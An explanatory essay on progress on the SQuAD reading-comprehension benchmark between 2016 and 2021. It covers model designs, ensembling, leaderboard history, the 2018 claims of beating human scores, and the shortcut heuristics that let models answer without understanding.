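Repeated passes help much more when a task needs several steps. In the original paper, Shen, Huang and colleagues also tested ReasoNet on an artificial task, in which each paragraph listed one-way links between 18 numbered points and the model had to decide whether one point could be reached from another. A single-turn version answered 76% correctly, and the full ReasoNet answered 98%. The gain on SQuAD was about a tenth as large, which fits the NewsQA team's finding that only 12% of SQuAD questions require combining several sentences. That finding may also explain why extra inference steps did not help r-net, where self-matching already passes information between distant sentences.

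### Attention over every layer

A deep network produces several representations of each word, including the embedding and the output of each LSTM layer. Most attention formulas compare only one of these. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *FusionNet*, argued that a model needs all of them.

In their example, a paragraph says that the Alpine Rhine forms the border between Switzerland and Liechtenstein, while the Danube separates Romania and Bulgaria. The question asks which country the Rhine separates Switzerland from. In the upper layers, the two rivers may look almost alike, since both are European rivers on a border. The word embeddings distinguish the names but do little to connect "forms the border" with "separates".

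FusionNet therefore joins all the versions of a word end to end. Huang and colleagues call the result the "history of word". It has 1,400 numbers when the paragraph attends to the question and 2,400 when the paragraph attends to itself. If *a*ᵢ is the history of one word and *b*ⱼ the history of another, the attention score is

*s*ᵢⱼ = f(*U* *a*ᵢ) · *D* f(*U* *b*ⱼ)

*U* is a matrix of trained weights that reduces each history to 250 numbers, *f* replaces negative numbers with zero, and *D* gives each of the 250 numbers its own weight. The formula uses the same *U* for both words. A more common formula has a separate matrix for each word, but Huang and colleagues suspected that two large matrices interfere with each other during training. The model scored 80.6 F1 on the development set with the two-matrix formula. With the rest of the model unchanged, sharing one matrix raised the score to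 81.5, and adding *f* raised it to 83.6.

They also built the model up in stages:

| Version (development set) | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the question, comparing top-layer outputs only | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| The same, comparing full histories | 73.3 | 81.4 |
| Separate attention for each level of the question | 74.6 | 82.7 |
| Plus ordinary self-attention | 74.4 | 82.6 |
| Plus self-attention that compares full histories | 75.3 | 83.6 |

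The 8.2-point gain in the second row, apparently the biggest of the year, starts from an unusually weak model in the first row. That model scores 3 points below FastQA despite having better word representations, and it has no feature marking which paragraph words appear in the question. A word's history includes its embedding, so attention can find identical words by comparing histories. Much of the gain is probably the one that FastQA got from two extra numbers per word.

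Self-attention also added less in this table than in r-net's ablation. The ordinary version added nothing, compared with 2.8 points in r-net, and the version with full histories added 0.9. Self-attention seems to help less once the attention to the question is strong enough.

FusionNet scored 83.9 F1 on the test set as a single model in September 2017, and in early October it led the leaderboard for both single models and ensembles.

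### Training on F1

Ordinary training rewards a network only for giving high probability to the exact start and end that a crowdworker marked. Xiong, Zhong and Socher (2017) pointed out in *DCN+* that this treats a nearly right answer like a useless one. Suppose the question is which team people consider one of the greatest in NBA history, and the reference answer is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". "Warriors" is a reasonable answer, but this training penalizes it as much as "history".

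Their model, an extension of the Dynamic Coattention Network, adds a reward based on F1. The network draws a random answer according to its own start and end probabilities. Training then compares that answer with the one the network currently considers best:

*R* = F1(drawn answer) − F1(current best answer)

Training makes the drawn answer more likely if *R* is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the example, suppose the current best answer is "Warriors", which has an F1 of 0.29. If the network draws "Golden State Warriors", with an F1 of 0.67, then *R* is 0.38 and that answer gains probability. If it draws "history", *R* is −0.29.

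This reward does not work alone. There are so many possible answers that the network rarely draws a good one by chance, and it learns almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained on both objectives at once and let the network learn how to balance them:

loss = *L*₁/(2*σ*₁²) + *L*₂/(2*σ*₂²) + log *σ*₁² + log *σ*₂²

*L*₁ is the ordinary loss and *L*₂ is the loss from the F1 reward. A large *σ* reduces the weight of its objective, and the log terms keep the network from making both *σ* values huge, which would give both objectives almost no weight. Training with the mixed objective scores lower than ordinary training at first, while the network learns from random draws, but soon scores higher.

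DCN+ also stacks a second layer of coattention on the first, so the paragraph's representation can attend to information from the first layer. The single model scored 83.1 F1 on both the development and test sets. On the development set, F1 fell by 1.6 points without the second layer, 1.0 without the F1 reward, and 0.7 without the modified decoder. The F1 reward also raised EM by 0.7, so its F1 gain did not come from trading exact answers for partial credit.

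### Contextual embeddings

Word embeddings in the 2016 models give "play" the same vector in a baseball report and a theater review. The LSTM on top can adjust for context, but it learns from only SQuAD's 87,599 training questions. Contextual embeddings come from a network that has already learned from much more text how to use context.

CoVe, an early form of contextual word vectors, came from a network trained to translate. DCN+ and FusionNet both used it, and it raised FusionNet's F1 by 1.1 points. Translation data is limited, however, because people have to translate the text.

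ELMo, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, developed at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, needs only ordinary text. It is a language model, trained on about 30 million sentences to do two things. One LSTM predicts each word from the words before it, and another predicts each word from the words after it. Training maximizes the sum, over every word *t*ₖ in a text of *N* words, of

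log p(*t*ₖ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁) + log p(*t*ₖ | *t*ₖ₊₁, …, *t*_N)

To predict well, the network has to work out from context which sense of "play" a sentence uses. Peters and colleagues found that the closest match to "play" in a sentence about a Broadway production came from a sentence about actors. GloVe gives the word the same closest neighbors in every sentence, and most of them relate to sport.

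Each word gets three lists from the language model. One depends only on its spelling, and the other two are the outputs of two LSTM layers. The SQuAD model uses a weighted sum of them:

ELMoₖ = *γ* (*s*₀*h*ₖ₀ + *s*₁*h*ₖ₁ + *s*₂*h*ₖ₂)

The weights *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂ add up to 1, and *γ* scales the weighted sum. The SQuAD model learns these four numbers during training, while the language model stays fixed. The SQuAD model appends the scaled sum to the ordinary word embedding and uses it again after the first recurrent layer.

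Peters and colleagues added ELMo to BiDAF with self-attention, which scored 80.8 F1 on the development set without it. Using only the language model's top layer raised the score to 84.7. Averaging all three layers gave 85.0, and learning the layer weights gave 85.2. Adding ELMo at a second point in the model raised the score by about another half point. Peters and colleagues stress the value of combining layers, but on SQuAD at least four-fifths of the improvement came from the top layer alone.

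Adding the language model raised the same baseline's leaderboard F1 from 81.0 in September to 85.8 in November, closing about a quarter of its gap to 100. CoVe had added 1.8 points to a different baseline. The 4.8-point increase is the easiest large gain of the year to attribute, because it came from one change to one published model, although the language model is far bigger than the network it feeds. BERT took this use of a language model much further in 2018.

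### How much ensembling added

Almost every team also submitted an ensemble. R-net's first ensemble had 20 networks, FusionNet's had 31 and ELMo's had 11. Stanford's leaderboard lists both kinds of entry for several systems, often only days apart:

| System | Single model F1 | Ensemble F1 | Gain | Share of lost points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Coattention Network, November 2016 | 75.9 | 80.4 | 4.5 | 19% |
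| ReasoNet, March 2017 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 3.2 | 15% |
| FusionNet, September and October 2017 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 2.1 | 13% |
| DCN+, October 2017 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 2.9 | 17% |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, November 2017 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 1.6 | 11% |
| SLQA+, December 2017 and January 2018 | 86.6 | 88.6 | 2.0 | 15% |

The gain from ensembling, in points, fell by more than half, mainly because better single models leave fewer errors to fix. The last column divides that gain by the number of points the single model fell short of 100. This share changed much less, staying between a tenth and a fifth.

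Combining networks adds 2 to 4 points, as much as most of the architectural changes. The 18-network version of r-net scored 84.0 in March 2017, and a single FusionNet scored about the same in September. Six months of new designs had let one network roughly match 18, which was real progress for anyone who wanted to use the system, since one network takes far less computation to run.

### What the ablations leave out

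An ablation is a good way to measure the effect of one change to a model, but it is little help in explaining why one team's model beat another's, because teams also changed things they never tested separately.

The first version of the Dynamic Coattention Network, for example, scored 75.6 F1 on the development set. The baseline for DCN+, which was the same design with CoVe, scored 79.9, a rise of 4.3 points before any of the changes the DCN+ paper proposed. Peters and colleagues put CoVe's contribution to such a baseline at 1.8 points. Character embeddings, which Huang and colleagues list as part of that model, probably account for some of the rest, and tuning may account for the remainder.

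Scores also rose for models that kept the same name. IBM's Multi-Perspective Matching model scored 75.1 as a single model in late December 2016, 77.8 in February 2017 and 78.8 in April. R-net went from 79.7 in February to 84.3 in October. Huang and colleagues noted that the r-net then on the leaderboard was an unpublished version, so outsiders could not tell which changes had raised its score.

A component's effect also depends on the model it is added to. FusionNet includes DrQA's part-of-speech and name features, while Microsoft's other team found that similar features did nothing for r-net. Both teams can be right, since the r-net group warned that its negative results held only for its exact settings. The same caution applies to every team's positive results.

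The best available breakdown of the gains comes from one family of models. BiDAF scored 77.3, BiDAF with self-attention 81.0, and the same model with ELMo 85.8. ELMo accounts for 4.8 of the 8.5 points gained. The other 3.7 came from self-attention and the smaller revisions introduced with it, whose effects can't be separated using the published scores. In ablations in r-net and FusionNet, self-attention added between 0 and 2.8 points, which suggests that the smaller revisions contributed a fair share of the 3.7.

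## How quickly did scores approach the human score?

Models closed almost half of the F1 gap to the human score in about two months, between late August and the start of November 2016. Closing the rest took almost 23 more months. The table below gives the main steps from Stanford's leaderboard for SQuAD 1.1. A negative gap means the model exceeded the human score of 82.304 EM and 91.221 F1.

| Date | System | EM | F1 | EM gap | F1 gap |
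|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2016 | Match-LSTM | 60.5 | 70.7 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| 1 November 2016 | Dynamic Coattention Network | 71.6 | 80.4 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| 9 March 2017 | ReasoNet | 75.0 | 82.6 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| 25 July 2017 | Interactive AoA Reader | 77.8 | 85.3 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 17 October 2017 | Interactive AoA Reader+ | 79.1 | 86.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 17 November 2017 | BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 81.0 | 87.4 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
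| 17 December 2017 | r-net | 82.1 | 88.1 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 January 2018 | r-net+ | 82.7 | 88.5 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 January 2018 | SLQA+ | 82.4 | 88.6 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| 26 September 2018 | nlnet | 86.0 | 91.7 | −3.7 | −0.5 |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT | 87.4 | 93.2 | −5.1 | −1.9 |
| 24 July 2021 | ANNA | 90.6 | 95.7 | −8.3 | −4.5 |

Match-LSTM and ANNA are single models, and the other ten entries are ensembles. The Interactive AoA Reader came from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech technology company.

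### Entries missing from the leaderboard

The surviving leaderboard is incomplete because teams' improved models often seem to have replaced their earlier entries, so it understates the best score for much of 2017.

On Stanford's surviving list, the best F1 as of mid-July 2017 is 83.5, but Jia and Liang, writing that month, gave the state of the art as 84.7. *Smarnet* (2017) reproduces the leaderboard from 14 July, the day Chen, Yang and colleagues submitted their own model, and an r-net ensemble is at the top with 84.7 F1. Stanford's list no longer has any r-net ensemble from before December 2017.

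Two other teams copied the leaderboard into their papers that year, which makes it possible to restore some of the lost scores:

| Date of copy | Source | r-net ensemble, EM | r-net ensemble, F1 | Best F1 on the surviving list by that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2017 | *R-NET* | 76.9 | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| 14 July 2017 | Chen and colleagues | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.5 |
| 4 October 2017 | Huang and colleagues | 78.2 | 85.2 | 85.3 |

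The May copy also lists an older r-net ensemble at 82.9, slightly above ReasoNet's 82.6, so ReasoNet may never have led the leaderboard, although it is the best surviving entry for March. Shen and colleagues wrote that the ensemble of their extended ReasoNet ranked first among published systems but second if they counted r-net.

The surviving list also lacks scores from systems other than R-net. Huang and colleagues' October copy has their own FusionNet first at 85.9 and an ensemble of the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader at 84.9. The surviving list has no Mnemonic Reader score between 82.4 in July and 88.5 the following February. It includes FusionNet's ensemble only from 24 October, at 86.0, by which time the Interactive AoA Reader+ had passed it. Microsoft's *Business AI Tops the SQuAD Leader Board*, a post celebrating FusionNet's first place, said that the top spot "changes frequently".

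With the r-net entries included, the best F1 rose from 84.0 in March 2017 to 84.7 by mid-July and 85.3 on 25 July. If they are left out, progress seems to stall between March and early July and then jump by 2.6 points in a few weeks. In early May, the best F1 was about 7.2 points below the human score, although the surviving list implies a gap of 8.7.

The dates are also approximate. Stanford lists SLQA+, Alibaba's model, under 5 January 2018, but *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, on the company's news site Alizila, dates the score to 11 January. *Multi-granularity hierarchical attention fusion networks for reading comprehension and question answering* (2018), the paper on SLQA+, reports that the model ranked first on 12 January. Stanford's date may be when the team submitted the model. A difference of a week hardly affects the overall pace, but when two entries are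 listed two days apart, the dates can't reliably show which reached a score first.

### The pace in points per month

None of the missing entries changes the scores at the start and end of the periods below, so they give a fair picture of the pace:

| Period | Days | F1 gain | F1 gain per 30 days | EM gain per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August to 1 November 2016 | 66 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
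| 1 November 2016 to 25 July 2017 | 266 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 25 July to 17 December 2017 | 145 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 17 December 2017 to 26 September 2018 | 283 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

As Rajpurkar and colleagues had expected, the rest of the gap was harder to close. After the first two months, F1 rose at about an eighth of its earlier rate.

The early gain looks fast partly because the comparison is between a single model in August and an ensemble in November. A single Dynamic Coattention Network scored 75.9, so about 4.5 of the 9.7 points came from ensembling. The gain between single models was 5.2 points in 66 days, or 2.4 per 30 days, which is still four times the later rate.

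From November 2016 to December 2017, F1 scores rose steadily, by a little over half a point per month. The gap to the human score shrank from 10.8 to 5.9 points in 266 days, then from 5.9 to 3.1 in 145. The second halving was quicker only because fewer points were left to gain; the monthly gain was almost the same in both periods.

Some of the rise could have come from teams adapting to the hidden test set. Miller and colleagues tested this by writing 7,938 new questions on Wikipedia articles and running more than 100 leaderboard models on them. Scores on the new test rose in a straight line with scores on the old one, by about 0.92 points of F1 for each extra point. If teams had overfitted the old test set, the line should have flattened among the highest-scoring models. At that rate, the 17.4-point rise between August 2016 and December 2017 would be about 16 points on new questions, so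 little of the progress came from overfitting, at least for questions of this kind.

### What would the early scores have predicted?

In November 2016 it was reasonable to expect models to reach the human score within months. Stanford released SQuAD on 16 June 2016 with a logistic regression that scored 51.0 F1, about 40 points below the human score (the 51.0 is from version 1.0, so the comparison is slightly inexact). Match-LSTM roughly halved the gap, to 20.5 points, in 72 days, and the Dynamic Coattention Network roughly halved it again, to 10.8 points, in another 66. In November 2016, Trischler and colleagues wrote that machine performance "has rapidly improved towards that of humans in recent months".

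One way to extrapolate is to assume that scores keep rising by the same number of points per day. F1 rose by 9.688 points in the 66 days to 1 November, or 0.147 per day. The remaining gap was 10.838 points, so

10.838 / 0.147 ≈ 74 days,

which would have put the best model level with the human F1 on 14 January 2017. It actually happened on 26 September 2018, more than 20 months later. The same calculation for EM gives 3 January 2017. The first entry above the human EM has the date 3 January 2018, exactly a year later.

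A more cautious forecast, in which the gap kept halving every ten weeks, would have put it at 5.4 points on 10 January 2017 and 2.7 on 21 March. The best ensemble's gap reached 5.4 points in early October 2017, with FusionNet, and 2.7 in January 2018, so this forecast was also about nine or ten months too early. Under this forecast, models would never reach the human score, because a gap that keeps halving never reaches zero, but the scoring allows models to exceed it.

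Both forecasts failed because they extrapolated from gains that teams could make only once, such as those from replacing the logistic regression with a neural network or a single network with an ensemble. After that, teams had to improve the networks themselves, and the 2017 ablations suggest that most individual changes added between half a point and three points.

Extrapolating from the slower period works much better. Between 1 November 2016 and 25 July 2017, F1 rose by 0.0185 points per day and EM by 0.0234. Extending those rates from July gives the following dates:

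| Measure | Gap on 25 July 2017 | Predicted crossing | Actual crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 4.5 | 1 February 2018 | 3 January 2018 |
| F1 | 5.9 | 11 June 2018 | 26 September 2018 |

The EM forecast is off by a month and the F1 forecast by three and a half. Two dates are a small sample, and this method would have missed the jump that BERT produced in October 2018. Still, the comparison suggests that nine months of slower progress predicted the dates fairly well, while the first two months after a neural baseline predicted them poorly.

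### Why EM closed first

In August 2016 the EM gap was larger than the F1 gap. By November the two were almost equal, and from then on the EM gap was smaller. In January 2018 r-net+ passed the human EM but was still 2.7 points short on F1.

The reason is in the answers that were not exact matches. All the F1 above the EM score comes from partial credit on those answers, and the average credit is

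(F1 − EM) / (100 − EM)

For r-net in December 2017, this is (88.126 − 82.136) / (100 − 82.136), or 0.34. Doing the same for the other systems gives:

| System | Answers that were not exact | Average F1 on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, August 2016 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| Dynamic Coattention Network, November 2016 | 28.4% | 0.31 |
| r-net, December 2017 | 17.9% | 0.34 |
| Human score | 17.7% | 0.50 |
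| nlnet, September 2018 | 14.0% | 0.41 |
| BERT, October 2018 | 12.6% | 0.46 |
| ANNA, July 2021 | 9.4% | 0.54 |

R-net and the crowdworkers failed to match a reference answer exactly about equally often, but the crowdworkers' inexact answers were much closer to a reference answer. Workers were mostly off by a few words, while a model also sometimes picked the wrong name or took its answer from the wrong sentence and scored zero.

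A model therefore had to be well above the human EM to match the human F1, which is 8.8 points short of 100. If a model's misses have an average F1 of 0.34, each percentage point of misses lowers its overall F1 by about 0.66 points, so it can miss only about 13% of the questions and still match the human F1. That corresponds to an EM of nearly 87, or 4.5 points above the human EM. When nlnet passed the human F1, its EM was 86.0, and its misses had also become somewhat better.

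Models therefore looked closer to people on EM than on F1. In December 2017 the EM gap was 0.2 points, or 16 of the 9,533 test questions. The F1 gap was 3.1 points, about the same as 295 questions going from no credit to full credit.

### Passing the human F1

The last few points of F1 took most of 2018. QANet, from Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon University, scored 89.7 as an ensemble in March and 90.5 in July. On 9 September an ensemble called nlnet, from the Microsoft Research Asia group that had built r-net, scored 91.202, which was 0.019 points below the human score, equivalent to about two questions. A new nlnet ensemble listed on 26 September scored 91.677 and was the first to exceed the human F1.

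Miller and colleagues calculated an average margin of error of 0.6 points on their new Wikipedia test, which is slightly smaller than the SQuAD test. Neither nlnet score differs from the human score by more than that, so the exact date on which a model passed the human score matters little. The following week, on 5 October, Google's BERT scored 93.160 as an ensemble and 91.835 as a single model. The ensemble was almost 2 points above the human score, well beyond that margin. The single model beat nlnet's ensemble and was 1.7 points above nlnet's best single model, which had scored 90.133 in September.

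BERT raised the best F1 by 1.5 points in nine days, while the previous 1.5 points had taken about eleven weeks. It was a bigger change of method than most in 2017, because a far larger share of what the network learned came from ordinary text rather than from SQuAD's questions.

The AI Index (2021) counts 25 months from the first neural entries to the human F1. It starts from a weaker version of Match-LSTM that scored 67.7, also listed under 27 August 2016. It counts only 10 months for version 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, even though the gap was much larger at first. The best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 was 5.4 F1 points below people on version 1.1 and 23.2 below on version 2.0.

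Much of the difference in speed is due to BERT. A model like BERT arrived more than two years after the release of version 1.1 but about five months after that of version 2.0. On version 2.0, the best score in mid-September 2018 was 77.1, and a single BERT model reached 83.1 on 8 November. An ensemble built on BERT passed the human F1 of 89.452 by 0.02 points on 20 March 2019.

### Other human scores, other dates

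The date when models caught up depends on which of the published human scores they had to match. These are the dates by which a model had passed each one:

| Human score | EM | F1 | EM passed by | F1 passed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, version 1.0 test set | 77.0 | 86.8 | 14 July 2017 (r-net) | 17 November 2017 (BiDAF with ELMo) |
| Crowdworkers, version 1.1 test set | 82.3 | 91.2 | 3 January 2018 (r-net+) | 26 September 2018 (nlnet) |
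| Trained researchers, development questions | 89.4 | 95.1 | 21 May 2019 (XLNet) | 10 April 2020 (LUKE) |

The scores come from different sets of questions, so the comparisons in the top and bottom rows are rough. Even so, the date when models passed the human F1 score differs by almost two and a half years between the lowest human score and the highest. Measured against the trained researchers, the gap in December 2017 was 7 points instead of 3, and models had closed about 71% of the August 2016 gap instead of 85%.

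Progress slowed after BERT. XLNet, a single model from Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon University, scored 95.1 F1 in May 2019, 1.9 points above BERT's ensemble. LUKE scored 0.3 points higher in April 2020. ANNA, a single model from LG AI Research, was the last system to take first place, with 90.6 EM and 95.7 F1 in July 2021.

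## Did machines beat humans at reading in January 2018?

In early January 2018, two programs passed Stanford's human score on SQuAD, but only on exact match (EM). Microsoft's r-net+ scored 82.650 and Alibaba's SLQA+ scored 82.440, against 82.304 for the crowdworkers. On F1, which gives partial credit, people still led r-net+ by 2.7 points and SLQA+ by 2.6. Within two weeks, several news outlets had told readers that computers could read better than humans.

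### What the companies claimed

Alibaba announced its result on 15 January. Alizila reported that Luo Si, chief scientist for language processing at Alibaba's research institute, called it "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". GeekWire (2018) quoted a company statement calling it "the first time that a machine has outperformed humans on such a test". The Alizila article made clear that the comparison was for exact match, but it left out F1.

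Alibaba's researchers claimed less in their technical paper, *Multi-granularity hierarchical attention fusion networks for reading comprehension and question answering*. They wrote that they were "among the first to surpass human EM performance" and listed both human scores underneath their own.

Microsoft claimed a "human parity milestone". Its announcement said that Alibaba had scored about the same as a human and that the two companies were tied for first place. Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia added that people were still much better than machines at understanding the complexity and nuance of language. Microsoft also said it was still working on problems such as concluding that John Smith is a US citizen from one sentence stating that he was born in Hawaii and another stating that Hawaii is in the US.

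Microsoft and Alibaba each have a claim to have been first. Microsoft said it submitted r-net+ on 3 January and Alibaba submitted SLQA+ on 5 January. But Bloomberg reported, in an article The Daily Star ran as *Alibaba's AI outguns humans in reading test*, that Microsoft's result became final a day after Alibaba's. Both accounts can be right, because Stanford had to run each program before it could publish a score. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of SQuAD's creators, wrote on Twitter that SLQA+ was the first model to exceed human-level performance on EM and that F1 was the next challenge. Microsoft later claimed that its R-NET system had been first.

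### The headlines

Fortune ran Bloomberg's story as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Li's *Artificial intelligence bot beats humans at reading in a first for machines*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the result paved the way for bots to replace people in customer service. Vincent's *No, machines can't read better than humans* (2018), in The Verge, quoted a headline that went further: "Robots can now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk". Feldman's *AI Software Outperforms Humans on Reading Comprehension Test* (2018) at least noted that the margin was slim.

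Some reports also described the test incorrectly. Bloomberg wrote that Alibaba's model had answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training material. The hidden test has 9,533 questions. The Next Web (2018), though skeptical of the hype, wrote that the AI could search all of Wikipedia, but it received one paragraph at a time.

Vincent was skeptical too, but he wrote that people got about 82.3% of the questions right. That figure is an exact match (EM) score, which measures only how often one worker's answer was identical to another's. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) gives an example about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One worker highlighted "Edinburgh" and two highlighted "Scottish Parliament building", and the mismatch lowered the human score even though nobody had misread anything.

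### The critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of deep learning, warned on Twitter on 15 January of "grossly misleading reports". He argued that SQuAD showed that machines "can highlight relevant passages in text, not that they understand those passages". He was right that the test requires only highlighting, but the crowdworkers did nothing more either, so their scores don't show understanding. We assume people understand a text because of the other things they can do with it.

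A mistake by Microsoft's model is better evidence for Marcus's view. One question asked which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in the 2015 season. The model chose Josh Norman, who had four, over Kurt Coleman, who had seven. "You need some very simple reasoning here, but the machine cannot get it", Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft said in *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018), an Associated Press report. Few people who read the paragraph carefully would make this mistake, although it is only one question and the workers made mistakes too.

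Percy Liang, another of SQuAD's creators, told The Verge that even elementary school reading exercises were harder than SQuAD. They often include questions about why a character did something, or what would have happened otherwise, while a SQuAD answer is always a phrase in the paragraph. He compared the programs to a student who does well on tests without knowing the subject.

Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, blamed the media and corporate publicity for the confusion, but Stanford was also partly responsible. Goldberg said Stanford had tested people only to check the dataset's quality, not to measure how well humans read. Yet Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they collected the extra answers partly "to get an indication of human performance", and they used the result to argue that models had plenty of room to improve. Stanford also put a row labeled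 "Human Performance" at the top of its leaderboard, so it isn't surprising that journalists took it at face value.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that nothing could do better than people on this test, because people decide what is correct. He found it impressive that the programs had matched the human score. People do set the standard, but a program that learns how crowd workers tend to highlight answers can still score higher than any one worker.

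### Was the lead more than luck?

Alibaba's claim was true of the measure it named. Stanford had published the human EM long before, and it ran both programs itself on the hidden questions. SQuAD was also fairer than some later benchmarks in one way, because people and programs answered the same questions. Declerck and colleagues found that the organizers of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests from 2019, had tested people on only a small part of the test set, as little as 3% for one task. SQuAD's human score had weaknesses that favored the models, such as the extra reference answer, but neither company had designed the score.

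It is less clear that the programs would have stayed ahead on a different set of questions, because their leads were small. By EM, the workers matched a reference answer on 7,846 of the 9,533 test questions. SLQA+ matched on 7,859, a lead of 13 questions, and r-net+ on 7,879, a lead of 33.

The test questions are a sample from all the questions that workers might have written. If a program has the same chance *p* of an exact match on each of *n* independent questions, the standard error of its score, which measures how much the score typically varies from one sample to the next, is

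√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.823 × 0.177 / 9,533) ≈ 0.0039

That is about 0.4 points, or 37 questions. A program with a true EM of 82.3 would score between about 81.5 and 83.1 on 95% of such tests, and both companies' scores are well inside that range. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the questions are not independent. Miller and colleagues count only 46 source articles, and several questions often share a paragraph.

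A better test would compare the model and the worker question by question. Questions that both matched or both missed do not affect the lead, so the test uses only the rest. If the model alone matched *b* questions and the worker alone matched *c*, the lead is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is about √(*b* + *c*) when the two are equally good. The lead is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 times this standard error.

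The test set is hidden, so outsiders do not know *b* and *c*, but the totals limit what they could be. The workers missed 1,687 questions and r-net+ missed 1,654. That lead of 33 would be significant only if *b* + *c* were 283 or less. The workers and r-net+ would then have to have missed at least 1,529 of the same questions, or 92% of r-net+'s misses. For SLQA+, the overlap would have to be 99%.

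Overlap that high is very unlikely, because most of the workers' misses were small differences in which words they highlighted, while models also picked the wrong name or sentence. If the worker also missed half of the questions that r-net+ missed, r-net+'s lead would be only 0.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

The human total also depends partly on luck, because it uses whichever worker's answer Stanford listed second. If each question had three answers and Stanford picked one at random, the total would typically vary by about 24 to 34 questions, depending on how often all three workers disagreed. A different order of answers could therefore have erased either lead.

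Several strong programs were close to the human score, so one of them was likely to land just above it sooner or later. The first clear lead on the surviving leaderboard came on 19 March 2018, when an ensemble of Google's QANet scored 83.877 on EM, matching 150 more questions than the workers did. That lead is 2.9 standard errors even if the ensemble's misses were independent of the workers'. Ensembles therefore overtook this human score on EM, but the evidence only became strong nine weeks after the headlines.

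### One network or fifteen

Both companies' winning entries were ensembles. SLQA+ combined 15 networks, which Alibaba trained with identical settings. The single models were well short of the human score:

| System | Type | Date on leaderboard | EM | Exact matches compared with workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-net+ | Ensemble | 3 January 2018 | 82.650 | +33 |
| SLQA+ | Ensemble | 5 January 2018 | 82.440 | +13 |
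| r-net+ | Single | 3 January 2018 | 79.901 | −229 |
| SLQA+ | Single | 13 January 2018 | 80.436 | −178 |
| QANet | Single | 27 February 2018 | 82.209 | −9 |
| MARS | Single | 9 May 2018 | 82.587 | +27 |

MARS, from the Chinese online tutoring company Yuanfudao, is the first single model on Stanford's surviving list to score above humans on exact match (EM). Its lead was also within sampling error.

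The rules did not exclude ensembles, and a company can use one in a product if it pays for the extra computation. But the human score came from one worker per question, and combining several workers' answers would probably have raised it too.

Ensembling added 2.0 points to SLQA+'s EM on the test set. Removing ELMo, a pre-trained language model, lowered the EM of Alibaba's single model from 80.0 to 77.6 on the development set. Both differences are much larger than the 0.14-point lead over the human score.

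### A fair headline

Fortune's headline was wrong about "read" because SQuAD tested one narrow kind of reading, and about "you" because the human score came from hurried crowdworkers. Practiced researchers later scored about 7 points higher on exact match (EM).

Exaggeration of this kind can also hurt the field. Declerck and colleagues wrote that claims of superhuman performance often end in disappointment when a system is used on real-world data. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was more careful, praising the result on LinkedIn but writing that computers were still a long way from reading general text as people do.

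The result was still an achievement. Rajpurkar told The Verge that before SQuAD, nobody could have said for certain that computers would ever match people on factual questions about Wikipedia. A fair headline would have been "AI matches crowdworkers on one of two scores in a Wikipedia quiz". "Matches" is more accurate than "beats" because the leads were too small to rule out luck. On the other score, F1, people were still clearly ahead.

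## Did higher scores mean better reading?

Between 2016 and 2018, models clearly got better at answering SQuAD questions, but a program may be able to answer many of them without understanding the text.

### A shortcut that often works

Weissenborn and colleagues matched much more complicated models with FastQA, a simple network whose input marks which paragraph words occur in the question. This made them suspect that the questions were easier than they looked. One question is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage says that people built numerous palaces and churches, and a later sentence lists examples with years in parentheses. To understand this, a reader has to connect the two sentences and realize that the years refer to the building work. But because "when" calls for a date, a program can simply pick the one next to "St. Kazimierz Church" and get the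 correct answer, 1688–1692.

"Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler" describes a context/type matching heuristic, which chooses a span of the type the question asks for with as many question words as possible around it.

To find out how well a model could do by matching answer types and nearby question words, they built a network that does little else. It takes the question word, such as "who" or "how many", or the noun phrase after "what" or "which", as the expected answer type. Then it gives every span of up to ten words two scores. One measures how well the span and the five words on either side fit that type. The other measures how many question words appear within 5, 10 and 20 words to the left and right. The network picks the span with the highest total. It mostly averages words together, so it captures very little of their order.

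It scored 56.2 F1 on the development set, 5 points above the logistic regression, and 37.6 on the harder NewsQA questions. FastQA, which also reads the words in order, scored 76.3 on SQuAD, so the crudest form of the shortcut doesn't explain 20 points of FastQA's score. FastQA might be doing something better than the shortcut, or it might be applying the same shortcut while recognizing dates, names and complete phrases more accurately.

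Weissenborn and colleagues checked some of FastQA's answers by hand. The heuristic covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and 35 of 55 errors came directly from applying it. One question asks which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism. FastQA answered "Tibetan", a religious-sounding word next to "Buddhism". The correct answer, Taoism, came later in the same sentence.

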